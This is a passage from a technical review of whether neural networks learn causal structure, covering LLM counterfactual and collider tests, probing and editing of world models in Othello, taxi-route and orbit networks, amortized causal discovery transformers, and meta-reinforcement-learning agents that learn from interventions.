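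Real counterfactual questions seldom have a single correct answer. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, August 2026) tested six models on 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The models answered in essays, which GPT-5.4 graded. Half of the score depended on whether the essay clearly stated each causal step, and half on whether it covered a list of points expected in a good answer. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1%. GPT-5.5 stated its causal steps more clearly on scientific and technical questions (72.8%) than on historical and social ones (57.4%).

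Wang and colleagues conclude that fluent stories often hide fragile causal reasoning. Their test gives only limited support for this, because a step can get full marks for being clearly stated even if false, and a sound essay can lose marks for leaving an obvious step implicit. It is also hard to tell whether 64.6% is low without knowing how a good historian or engineer would score. OpenAI made both the grader and the top-scoring model, GPT-5.5, which may have raised that model's score. None of these tests covers the strongest models of December 2026, so their scores don't show the limits of current models.

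### Models and people on the same problems

People make systematic mistakes about causes too, so errors alone don't show that a model lacks causal understanding. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 48 people on colliders, where two independent causes share an effect. For example, some participants read that urbanisation and low interest in religion each increase social mobility, while others read that the same factors reduce it, so general knowledge was little help.

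Reasoning about a collider, an effect with two causes, requires explaining away. Suppose each cause is independently present half the time, and the effect occurs whenever at least one is present. If you see the effect, the probability of the first cause is 2/3. If you then learn that the second cause is present, that probability falls back to 1/2, because the second cause already accounts for the effect. Someone who merely associates the three would expect the second cause to make the first more likely.

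People explained away only weakly. GPT-4o did so most strongly, followed by Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro made the associative mistake. People made a similar mistake when they knew nothing about the effect, thinking that one cause made the other more likely although the two were independent. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro showed this bias more strongly than people, and Claude 3 Opus showed it least.

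Dettki and colleagues also fitted a simple causal model to each set of answers. The correlation between the fitted model and the answers was 0.89 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.88 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.78 for people. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have drawn their answers towards the middle. GPT-4o, by contrast, often treated the causes as almost certain to produce the effect.

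The models' answers also depended more on whether a story was about weather, economics or society, although the causal structure was always the same. This suggests that they relied more on what they knew about the subject, as the recital view predicts. But that knowledge can't account for the explaining away by GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, because both models did this in stories where the stated effects ran in opposite directions.

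## Whether accurate prediction means the network has found the mechanism

A network can make accurate predictions without having found the mechanism behind its data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into the seven columns of a grid 1,000 rows high, until it is full. A program that ignores the game and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

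Researchers have two main ways to investigate whether a network has found the mechanism. They can examine its activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output, or they can test whether what it has learned carries over to a new task that depends on the same mechanism.

### Reading and editing a board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello. In this board game, each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network learned to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, without seeing a board or the rules, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when the researchers left every game that began with one of them out of the training data, the error rate rose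 only to 0.02%, so memorisation can't explain the network's accuracy.

The researchers looked for a representation of the board inside the network by training probes. A probe is a small separate program that learns to predict something from the network's activations, here whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with 26% for a similar probe on an untrained network.

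The moves determine the board, so a powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the moves in the network's activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern because Li and colleagues' successful probes were nonlinear. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of activations, got over 20% of squares wrong. But in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed that the network does encode the board linearly, with squares represented as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. This makes sense for a network that predicts both players' moves in turn. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same encoding, with nearly perfect accuracy, in a separately trained network.

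Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations correlate with the board, and the network might never use that information. Editing the activations tests directly whether it does, just as an intervention tests a suspected cause. Li and colleagues ran Othello-GPT partway, changed its activations until the probe's output for one disc changed, and let the network finish. They repeated the edit in each later layer because those layers also use unedited information about the original board.

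If the network uses the encoded board, it should now predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. Across 1,000 edits, it made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Its predictions from before the edits would have averaged 2.68 errors on the edited boards. For boards that can't occur in a legal game, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially convincing because no training game contained such a board.

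The evidence that the network represents the rules of Othello is weaker. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, trained linear probes that could distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal move, such as playing on an occupied square. But a network that learns to predict legal moves has to separate them from illegal ones somewhere, whatever method it uses. Cao and colleagues did not test whether editing these encodings changes the network's moves, and left that to future work.

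### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In Vafa and colleagues' main experiment, the mechanism was a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They trained networks on routes, each with an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". Some networks learned from shortest routes and others from random walks. Almost all the turns the networks predicted were legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activations over 90% of the time.

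But if two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, they should have the same possible continuations. On a test of whether the networks followed this rule, where a perfect map would score 1, the random-walk network scored 0.50 and the shortest-route network 0.10. To draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, the researchers had to add flyovers and streets with impossible directions.

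They also tested detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid:

| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

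The random-walk network was larger and had about 30 times as many training routes, but the variety of the routes probably mattered more. A third network, as large as the random-walk one, learned from 31 million slightly varied shortest routes, but only 64% of its routes were valid with 1% detours.

The detour test does not show what in the network fails. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network and found an accurate map inside it. In one experiment, they changed the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection next to the destination. The network then chose the right turn for the new position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection. In another, they inserted an intersection's encoding and gave the network a turn. For 77% of streets, the encoding that grew most was that of the intersection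 the turn leads to.

They attribute many of the network's errors to overlap between the encodings of thousands of intersections. If a taxi has made many turns but is still far from its destination, which rarely happens in the training data, the signal for its true position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can exceed it. Strengthening the correct signal raised success on their version of the detour test from 63% to 72%. This supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the routes still failed.

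The reply also applies only to the random-walk network. In the shortest-route network, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% of intersections. (The 2024 probe was right 91% of the time on this network, but that figure averages over positions on routes, so busy intersections count for more.) Yet 97% of the routes this network produced were the shortest possible, so it did its task very well with, at best, a poor map.

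A larger network wouldn't necessarily have a better map. Beckmann and colleagues also tested a random-walk network with the design used in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025). This network had about a seventeenth as many parameters as the original but completed 78% of the detour routes. Training a network of this size to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn made its encoding of streets more accurate but barely improved its detour score.

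### Orbits and Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested transfer to a new task. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further on a smaller set of new data, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. According to Newton's law,

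F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the star's mass and r is the distance between them.

After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on about 9,000 varied systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. When the predictions came from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

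That comparison favours the simple method, since a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit and the network couldn't infer the mass from positions. The network's failure is still striking, because the fine-tuning data included two force values from each test system, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance.

They also gave positions and ten force values from each of five solar systems to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. Newton's law was surely in these models' training data, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. The test was small, and all three models are now old.

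In the same study, Othello networks fine-tuned to reproduce the board often produced wrong boards that still allowed exactly the right next moves. The networks seemed to have kept only as much of the board as they needed for the next prediction. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) makes the general point that knowing the full state of a world is sufficient for predicting the next step, but not necessary. Training on Othello did help in at least one transfer test, however. After fine-tuning to say which colour had more discs, a GPT-style network trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that had started from scratch.

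#### Did fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning changed what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 test sets from outside the training range, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network's predictions. The fine-tuned network's encodings of speed and distance had also become weaker.

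Internò and colleagues blame the failures on narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This could explain the poor results for our solar system, but not the wrong formulas, because the data for those included stars of many masses. Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more beforehand than it had. In a supernova simulation, where the original network predicted poorly, a linear probe for energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2 before fine-tuning but 0.71 after, apparently because the network learned about energy during the test.

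In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a different problem. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this too imprecisely to calculate distances well. Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on continuous coordinates. They added some noise to make the networks more robust and varied how many past positions each network received.

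| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The scores show how accurately a linear probe could read each quantity. A planet's next position over a short time step Δt is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

Here r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, which equals the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so a network given only two positions must compute the acceleration to predict the curve. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue along it, much as Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them.

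The networks that saw more positions made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Selecting for accuracy here would favour networks that had not found Newton's mechanism. Liu and colleagues obtained the Newtonian network by imposing a limit they already knew suited Newton's law.

This also weakens Internò and colleagues' reply. Its correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, which is no better than the result of reading the force from Liu and colleagues' ellipse-fitting network. So the original network could have encoded something close to the force without using it to predict orbits. Editing the encoded force and checking whether the predicted path bends would help to settle this, but both replies only read out what the networks encode.

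### From a model of the state to a model of causes

Editing a network's activations shows what causes its output, but not whether the network has learned what causes what in the world. Suppose a network trained on the exercise survey has an activation that represents whether somebody exercises, and switching it on raises the predicted chance of being healthy from 58% to 82%. The edit would show that the network uses the activation, but 82% would be the wrong prediction for an intervention, because making everyone exercise leaves the chance at 70%.

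Othello and the taxi routes can't reveal this kind of mistake because they have no confounders. A move changes the board in the same way whether a player chose it for a good reason or at random, and a turn north from a given intersection always leads to the same place. So a network that learns what follows each move also learns what would happen if somebody made that move. The Othello network encodes the current board, while the taxi network's encoding of streets also includes the effects of actions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues) reports a similar result for Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program whose network represents good future moves and relies on them in certain positions. But none of these experiments tests whether a network can tell a cause from a correlation.

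The orbit networks come closer to such a test. If an asteroid knocked a planet off course, a network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would mix positions from before and after the collision, while one that computes the force would need only two positions from the new path. Liu and colleagues expect networks of the second kind to predict better in unfamiliar conditions, as the theorems about robust agents would suggest, but did not test this. On undisturbed orbits, the ellipse-fitting network predicts better.

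## Whether networks can be trained to infer causal graphs from data

Othello-GPT and the orbit networks were trained to predict what comes next, so any causal structure they learned was a by-product. Researchers can train a network on causal discovery itself by showing it many datasets along with the causal graphs behind them. Unlike a language model answering Corr2Cause questions, a network trained this way takes a table of measurements without any words as input, so it can't rely on what people have written about smoking or altitude. Users supply the list of variables, so the network doesn't have to find them in raw data.

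### Training on simulated causal models

Few real datasets come with a known causal graph, so researchers simulate the training data:

1. Draw a random causal graph.
2. Give each variable a random equation and some noise, which turns the graph into a structural causal model.
3. Run the model to produce a table with one column per variable and one row per sample. Some rows may come from interventions.
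4. Have the network estimate the probability of each possible arrow, and adjust it so that the true graph becomes more probable.

After many rounds of training, a network can estimate the causal graph for a new dataset in a single pass. Most older methods start afresh with each dataset, either testing which variables are independent or searching for the graph that fits best.

Two teams developed this approach. *Learning to Induce Causal Structure* (Ke, Chiappa and colleagues, 2022) introduced a network called CSIvA, and *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning* (Lorch, Sussex and colleagues, 2022) introduced one called AVICI. Both are transformers, the kind of network behind language models, whose attention layers combine information from different parts of the input. Here the layers alternate between attention along rows, which relates the values of different variables in one sample,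 and attention down columns, which captures how one variable is distributed across samples. The input can also record which variable, if any, an intervention set in each row.

CSIvA fills in a grid of possible arrows one cell at a time, taking its earlier decisions into account. AVICI computes all the probabilities at once. It summarises each variable i by two lists of numbers, uᵢ for its role as a cause and vᵢ for its role as an effect. The probability of an arrow from i to j is then

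P(i → j) = σ(τ uᵢ·vⱼ + b)

where uᵢ·vⱼ measures how well the two lists match, τ and b are learned numbers, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1.

AVICI's simpler output can't represent how edges depend on each other. Suppose that data on exercise, fitness and health leave the chain, the fork and the reversed chain equally likely. AVICI can give "exercise → fitness" and "health → fitness" a probability of 1/3 each, but it can't express that the two never occur together. Its output therefore allows the collider (exercise → fitness ← health), which the data rule out.

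Both networks did better than older methods in their first tests. Ke and colleagues tested CSIvA on three published causal models that it had not trained on. It made 3 errors on the lung disease graph Asia, 5 on the 11-protein graph Sachs, and 10 on the medical graph Child. The best older method for each graph made 4, 9 and 14 errors, and a graph with no arrows would have 8, 17 and 25. The test data were also simulated, because Ke and colleagues sampled them from the published models, though they describe this as a test of transfer from simulation to reality.

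Lorch and colleagues tested AVICI on systems of 30 variables. With linear equations, its F1 score was 0.67 with observational data alone and 0.82 when half of the rows came from interventions, compared with 0.55 and 0.74 for the best older methods. On data from a simulator of gene activity, it scored 0.34 with interventions, while no older method exceeded 0.09. It scored zero on the simulator data without interventions, because it gave almost none of the true arrows a probability above one half.

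### How the training data determine the answer

Training rewards the network for giving the true graph a high probability. Ke and colleagues show that a network with unlimited capacity would do best by learning the posterior distribution, which is

P(graph | data) ∝ P(data | graph) × P(graph)

The simulator determines both factors on the right. P(graph) is how often it draws that graph, and P(data | graph) depends on the equations and noise it uses. A well-trained network therefore approximates what someone who knew the simulator's settings should believe after seeing the data.

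For example, suppose X is normally distributed with variance 1, and Y = 0.6X plus independent normal noise with variance 0.64. Y then also has variance 1, and its correlation with X is 0.6. The reversed model, X = 0.6Y plus the same kind of noise, produces the same distribution. If the simulator draws both directions equally often, even the best possible network can only assign each direction a probability of 50%.

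The direction can be identified from the data if the noise isn't normal. Let X and the noise each be uniform between −1 and 1, and let Y = X + noise. Whatever the value of X, Y can fall anywhere in a range 2 units wide. But if Y is 0, X can be anything from −1 to 1, whereas if Y is 1.9, X must be between 0.9 and 1. If Y caused X linearly, with noise independent of Y, X would have the same spread at every value of Y. So if we know that the true model is linear with independent noise, X must be the cause.

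Without that knowledge, the data don't determine the causal direction. The *CDFM* paper includes a theorem that any joint distribution of two variables fits some structural causal model in either direction. In the uniform example, the reversed model would need an equation in which the effect of the noise on X depends on Y. A network that outputs "X causes Y" with high confidence has learned from its training data that such equations are rare or absent.

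Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, tested this with two causal models that generate exactly the same data. In one, X causes Y through the equation Y = −X + noise, and both X and the noise follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. In the other, Y causes X through a curved equation with a different noise distribution. A version of CSIvA trained only on the linear model learned to answer that X causes Y, and one trained only on the curved model learned the opposite. A third version, trained on equal amounts of both, did no better than chance.

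An ideal network trained on a 90:10 mixture would be 90% confident in the more common direction, although nothing in the data favours it. A network trained only on the linear model would be completely confident and always wrong on data from the curved model. A network's confidence is therefore reliable only to the extent that its training assumptions match the world.

### Unfamiliar mechanisms and new combinations

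Montagna and colleagues also tested less contrived mismatches. They trained networks on thousands of two-variable datasets generated with linear equations, nonlinear equations, or nonlinear equations whose output was cubed. Most of the networks were almost always right on new datasets of the same kind, but on a kind of equation they hadn't seen, they were right about half the time, which is chance. The networks also stayed at chance on linear data with normal noise, even after training on such data, as the theory requires.

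Networks trained on several kinds of equation had error rates of about 20% on both linear and nonlinear data, compared with about 50% for networks trained only on a different kind of equation from the one tested. The total number of training datasets was the same. Training on six noise distributions also reduced errors. Mixing two identifiable models can make both ambiguous, as in the Gumbel example, but Montagna and colleagues show that such cases make up a negligible share of the models in a broad family that includes all three kinds of equation.

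These experiments covered only two variables, one type of network and purely observational data. They still count against the hope of Lopez-Paz and colleagues (2015) that learning from examples would greatly reduce the need for explicit assumptions, because the assumptions are now in the simulator instead of the algorithm.

This need not contradict the 2022 results, which led Lorch and colleagues to call AVICI highly robust to changes in the data. Their main tests changed the type of graph, the noise and the numbers in the equations, but not the basic class of equation. AVICI was robust in the sense that it still beat the older methods, but even under these changes its accuracy dropped on nonlinear data with interventions. The area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the arrows, fell from 0.97 to 0.65.

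In *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained AVICI networks on data that differed from the test data in only one respect, which was the type of graph, the type of equation or the noise. Each mismatch lowered accuracy, and a new type of equation lowered it most. Accuracy also fell when the training data included every graph type, equation type and noise distribution in the test, but never in that combination.

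Deng and colleagues conclude that the networks memorise particular configurations instead of learning how each part of a causal model works separately. The drop in accuracy on new combinations is good evidence that the networks' knowledge is less modular than a statistician's. But "memorise" is too strong, because accuracy fell gradually and even the tests on familiar combinations used new datasets.

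Deng and colleagues instead train a new network for every dataset. Their method starts from a rough graph found by an older method, tries small changes, and collects graphs that fit the data well without too many arrows. It then fits equations to each graph, simulates new datasets from them, and trains the network on these. They report better results than with either a fixed network or older methods. But training a network for each dataset gives up much of the speed that made the approach attractive. And when the data leave an arrow's direction open, the method can settle it only through the assumptions built into the fitted equations.

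### The larger networks of 2026

Several teams have responded by training networks on a much wider range of simulated models, hoping the range will cover most real datasets. They call these networks causal discovery foundation models, by analogy with language models that handle many tasks without retraining.

In *Arrow*, Thompson, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 37 million parameters, about nine times as many as AVICI, on more than 100 million simulated datasets. Each dataset had 2 to 100 variables and 100 to 2,000 rows, and was generated with linear or nonlinear equations and normal, uniform or beta-distributed noise. Arrow first predicts which pairs of variables are linked, then ranks all the variables and points each link from the higher-ranked variable to the lower-ranked one, so the graph cannot contain loops. The training data included no interventions or hidden common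 causes.

In *TabCausal*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network of the same name on both observational and interventional data. CDFM's training was broader in other ways, covering yes-or-no and other discrete variables, missing values, measurement errors and, in 15% of the training batches, hidden common causes.

In the exercise example, suppose a dataset records exercise and health but not age, their common cause. A network never trained on hidden common causes can represent the correlation only as an arrow from exercise to health or the reverse, and both are wrong. CDFM can instead draw a double-headed arrow, which stands for an unmeasured common cause, but it must still infer from the data which explanation is more likely.

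Both TabCausal and CDFM did best in their own developers' simulated tests. The table shows F1 scores from observational data, including those of the PC algorithm, which relies on independence tests:

| | TabCausal's tests | CDFM's tests |
|---|---|---|
| CDFM | not tested | 0.55–0.59 |
| TabCausal | 0.81 | 0.38–0.41 |
| AVICI | 0.55 | 0.34–0.36 |
| Arrow | not tested | 0.19–0.20 |
| PC | 0.50 | 0.47–0.53 |

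TabCausal easily beat PC on its developers' tests but lost to it on CDFM's. Arrow also lost to PC on CDFM's tests, although it had beaten most rivals in its developers' experiments. This is partly because CDFM's tests used larger graphs (10 to 100 variables instead of 5 to 20) and many discrete variables, which were absent from Arrow's training data. But PC's score hardly changed between the two sets of tests, so the networks probably also scored lower because the kinds of data differed from those they were trained on. CDFM had an advantage because its tests drew largely on the kinds of mechanism in its training data.

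TabCausal's average score on its own tests rose from 0.81 to 0.95 when 200 of the 1,000 rows came from interventions.

Results on real data are much worse. Li and colleagues tested TabCausal on 13 real datasets, including protein measurements, records from computer systems and data from physical test chambers. Its average F1 score was 0.32 from observational data and 0.42 on the seven datasets with interventions. Both were the best averages of any method they tested, ahead of AVICI's 0.22 and 0.28.

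The best-known real dataset contains measurements of 11 proteins and related molecules in human immune cells. Thompson and colleagues tested Arrow on samples of 100 rows from it. They divided each method's errors by the number that a graph with no arrows would make, so an empty graph scores 1 and lower is better. Arrow scored 1.06, which was the best of six methods but worse than an empty graph. It found some true arrows but drew slightly more false ones, between proteins that have no direct link.

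Deng and colleagues used the same protein data to test a public version of AVICI that had been trained on an especially wide range of models. They measured how often a method gives a true arrow a higher probability than an absent one, where guessing scores 50%. AVICI scored 97.8% on simulated data similar to its training data but 62.3% on the proteins, below PC's 67.1%. On realistic simulations of gene activity, AVICI scored 65.4% and PC scored 58.1%.

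Some of the predictions counted as errors on real data may be correct. The accepted protein graph is a consensus among experts, and Lorch and colleagues caution that such graphs can be incomplete. However, mistakes in the accepted graph would lower every method's score, so they can't explain why AVICI fell behind PC.

A related group of networks estimates the effect of a treatment directly, without inferring a graph. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) explains that these networks also train on simulated data and usually rely on familiar assumptions, such as that the recorded variables account for all confounding. This assumption can't be tested from the data alone. If age were missing from the exercise table, a network trained on that assumption would attribute the whole 24-point gap in health to exercise.

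### How simulated data can reveal the causal order

A network can also do well in simulations by using clues that real data don't contain. The best-known clue is variance. Suppose that a simulator generates a chain X1 → X2 → X3 → X4, in which each variable equals the previous one plus independent noise with variance 1. The variances add up along the chain, so they are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and anyone can recover the causal order by sorting the columns by variance. In general, if a variable has one cause with weight w,

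Var(effect) = w² × Var(cause) + Var(noise)

so the variance grows unless the weight or the noise is small enough to prevent it. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 warning by Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald that this pattern can make simulated tests easier than intended.

This inference is valid within the simulation. Montagna and colleagues note that if the equations are linear and all the noise has equal variance, the graph is identifiable even with normal noise. But in real data, a variable's variance depends on its units. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million without changing what causes what.

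An obvious remedy is to rescale every column to a variance of 1. This works for two variables, but in longer chains it leaves another clue, because the correlations between neighbours also grow:

| | X2 | X3 | X4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance before rescaling | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Correlation with previous variable, columns rescaled at the end | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Correlation with previous variable, each column rescaled before generating the next | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

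The inherited variation grows along the chain while the new noise stays the same, so the correlation between neighboring variables strengthens in the direction of the arrows. A network could learn this pattern and use it to tell a chain from its reverse, although the two belong to the same Markov equivalence class. Arrow's simulator avoids this by rescaling each variable immediately after generating it, as in the last row.

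### Causal inference or pattern recognition

A sceptic could say that these networks only recognise patterns. They learn which features of a data table go with which causal graph, using graphs that the simulator supplies as labels, and they never intervene on anything themselves. The labels are causal facts, as are many sentences in a language model's training text, so the causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule out success.

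Like a trained network, the PC algorithm turns tables of data into graphs by a fixed procedure, and researchers call that causal discovery. If a network has learned to detect that the spread of X depends on Y while the spread of Y doesn't depend on X, it is using the same evidence a statistician would. A correct graph predicts the effects of interventions equally well whichever method produced it. So for data that resemble the simulated training data, it makes no practical difference whether the network's procedure counts as causal discovery.

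PC relies on a few explicit assumptions. If they hold and there is enough data, it finds the right equivalence class, whatever the form of the equations. A network's assumptions are implicit in the simulator's settings and in what the network learned from the simulated data, and Lorch and colleagues acknowledge that AVICI has no theoretical guarantee. The drop in performance on new combinations of features suggests that users can't safely assume a network will work well on their data just because each feature appeared in its training.

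A network's probabilities are only a partial safeguard. AVICI's probabilities were accurate to within about 2 percentage points on average, even on simulated data outside its training range, and were more accurate than those of older methods. But as the Gumbel example shows, the data may give no sign that a network's assumption about the equations is wrong. Users can reduce this risk by training a network on a realistic simulator of their own field, such as the gene activity simulator that Lorch and colleagues used.

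Researchers can also supply more data from interventions, which makes the network's answer depend less on the simulator. CSIvA's errors fell almost steadily as the share of data from interventions rose from zero to 100%, and in other tests it did nearly as well without information about which variable had been set. In all these experiments, the simulator selected the interventions, and the network only received the results.

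## Whether agents trained by reward learn causal inference from their own interventions

Unlike CSIvA and AVICI, an agent trained by reward has to choose its own interventions, and it may never receive a true causal graph. In 2019, Dasgupta and colleagues tested whether such an agent can learn to infer causes. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next, with 192 hidden units, which is tiny by current standards.

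### Two loops of learning

The method, meta-reinforcement learning, trains an agent on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. The outer loop is ordinary training, which adjusts the network's weights over millions of steps so that choices that earned reward become more likely. Because each episode has a different causal graph, no fixed answer keeps earning reward, and the network does better if it learns a procedure for investigating the current graph and using the results. This procedure, the inner loop, runs within a single episode through changes in the network's activations, and it still works when the weights are frozen, as they were in all the tests.

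Each graph had five variables, and each possible arrow between them was either absent or had a weight of +1 or −1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 graphs. A variable's value was the weighted sum of its direct causes plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One variable that had no causes was always hidden from the agent, so it could act as a confounder.

Each episode had five steps. In each of the first four, the agent chose a visible variable, the environment set it to 5, and the agent saw the resulting values. In the last step, the environment set a random visible variable to −5, and the agent saw which one. The agent then chose a variable and received its value as the reward. On average, a random choice earns −1.25 and avoiding the forced variable earns 0. To do better, the agent has to work out which variables the forced one affects.

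Dasgupta and colleagues tested the agents on 12 random graphs and all their relabelled versions, a total of 408 graphs that had not appeared in training.

### Seeing −5 and setting −5

The following graph fits the rules of the task. The visible variables are A, B, C and F, and the hidden variable happens to have no arrows:

B = A + noise

C = −A + noise

F = A − B − C + noise

The environment forces B to −5. Someone who treats this as an observation will infer what caused it. A contributes as much to the variation in B as B's own noise does, so the best guess is that A accounts for half of the −5. This gives A = −2.5, C = 2.5 and F = −2.5 + 5 − 2.5 = 0, which makes C look like the best choice.

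But forcing B cuts the arrow from A to B, so B's value gives no information about A. A and C stay at 0 on average, so F averages 0 + 5 − 0 = 5.

| | A | C | F | Choice | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = −5 treated as an observation | −2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | C | 0 |
| B = −5 treated as an intervention | 0 | 0 | 5 | F | 5 |

### The three experiments

In the first experiment, the agents could only observe. In the most successful version, when the agent chose a variable, it received a sample in which that variable happened to equal 5. This agent earned more reward (p = 6 × 10⁻⁵) than a program that knew the exact joint distribution of all the variables but treated the forced value as an observation. No purely associative method can do better than that program. The agent outperformed it only when the forced variable had a direct cause. We would expect this from causal inference, because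 observing a variable's value and setting it give the same answer when the variable has no direct cause.

An agent can sometimes learn the direction of an arrow by observation alone. In the graph above, B averages 5 in samples where A is 5, while A averages 2.5 in samples where B is 5. An agent that has learned that weights are always +1 or −1 and that all noise is equal can infer that A causes B. It gets these assumptions from the family of graphs it trained on, much as AVICI got its assumptions from the simulator. If the weights and noise levels could take any value, exactly the same data could come from a graph in which B causes A with a weight of 0.5.

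In the second experiment, the agent made real interventions. Overall, it did only slightly better than the observing agent (p = 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold). But the gain was clear when the forced variable shared a hidden cause with another variable (p = 10⁻⁵). This comparison is more informative because it isolates the cases where interventions should help most.

The third experiment tested counterfactual reasoning. The environment reused the noise from the fourth step, and the agent had to pick the variable that would have been highest in that step if the environment had forced a particular variable to −5. This agent earned more than the one that faced fresh noise (p = 2 × 10⁻⁵). The advantage appeared only when several variables tied for the highest average, because knowing the noise can break the tie.

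The third experiment is weaker evidence than the first two, partly because the agent can sometimes choose correctly just by remembering what it last saw. Suppose that in the fourth step it sets F to 5 and sees A = 0.1, B = 0.2 and C = −0.1. F affects none of these variables, so their values would have been the same if F had been −5, and B is the right choice. Other cases require the agent to subtract the effects of the earlier intervention, but the reported averages don't separate the two kinds of case. The possible gain in reward was also small. When two variables tie except for their own noise, knowing the noise adds only about 0.06 to the average reward.

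### Chosen and random interventions

In all three experiments, agents that chose which variables to investigate earned significantly more reward than agents that chose at random. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned to design good experiments.

However, random choice is a weak baseline here. There are four visible variables and four steps, and testing each variable once is generally enough if noise is negligible. Random choices cover all four variables in only 9% of episodes and test 2.7 different variables on average. An agent that tested the variables in a fixed order would do better without adapting to what it observed. The result shows that agents can learn a useful way to gather data through reward, but not that they chose each test based on the results of earlier ones.

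The graphs were also small, although the researchers found the same general pattern with six variables and, in a separate test, with quadratic equations. The test graphs came from the same family as the training graphs, with the same weights and noise, so a new graph might differ from a training graph by only one arrow. The first two experiments still count against the idea that training by reward can teach only correlations, because the network learned to treat forced values differently from observed ones without being given a causal graph or a rule for handling interventions.

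The second and third experiments are also limited because every action in their first four steps was already a clean intervention on one variable. A robot, by contrast, has to discover which of its movements would set a variable to a chosen value.

### Ordinary actions as interventions

Lansdell (2020), in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*, addressed this with a similar network in a simulated escape room. The room is a five-by-five grid with a button on each of three walls and a door on the fourth. Only one button opens the door in each trial. For 20 steps, the agent can only watch a white object bounce between the buttons. It then has 10 steps to move a grey object, and must press the right button and reach the door before it closes. There isn't enough time to try every button.

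After about 200,000 trials, the agent succeeded in a high proportion of attempts. The white object could move diagonally and the grey one couldn't, so the agent could not succeed by copying the white object's movements. It had to connect something it had seen with a different sequence of moves that would have the same effect.

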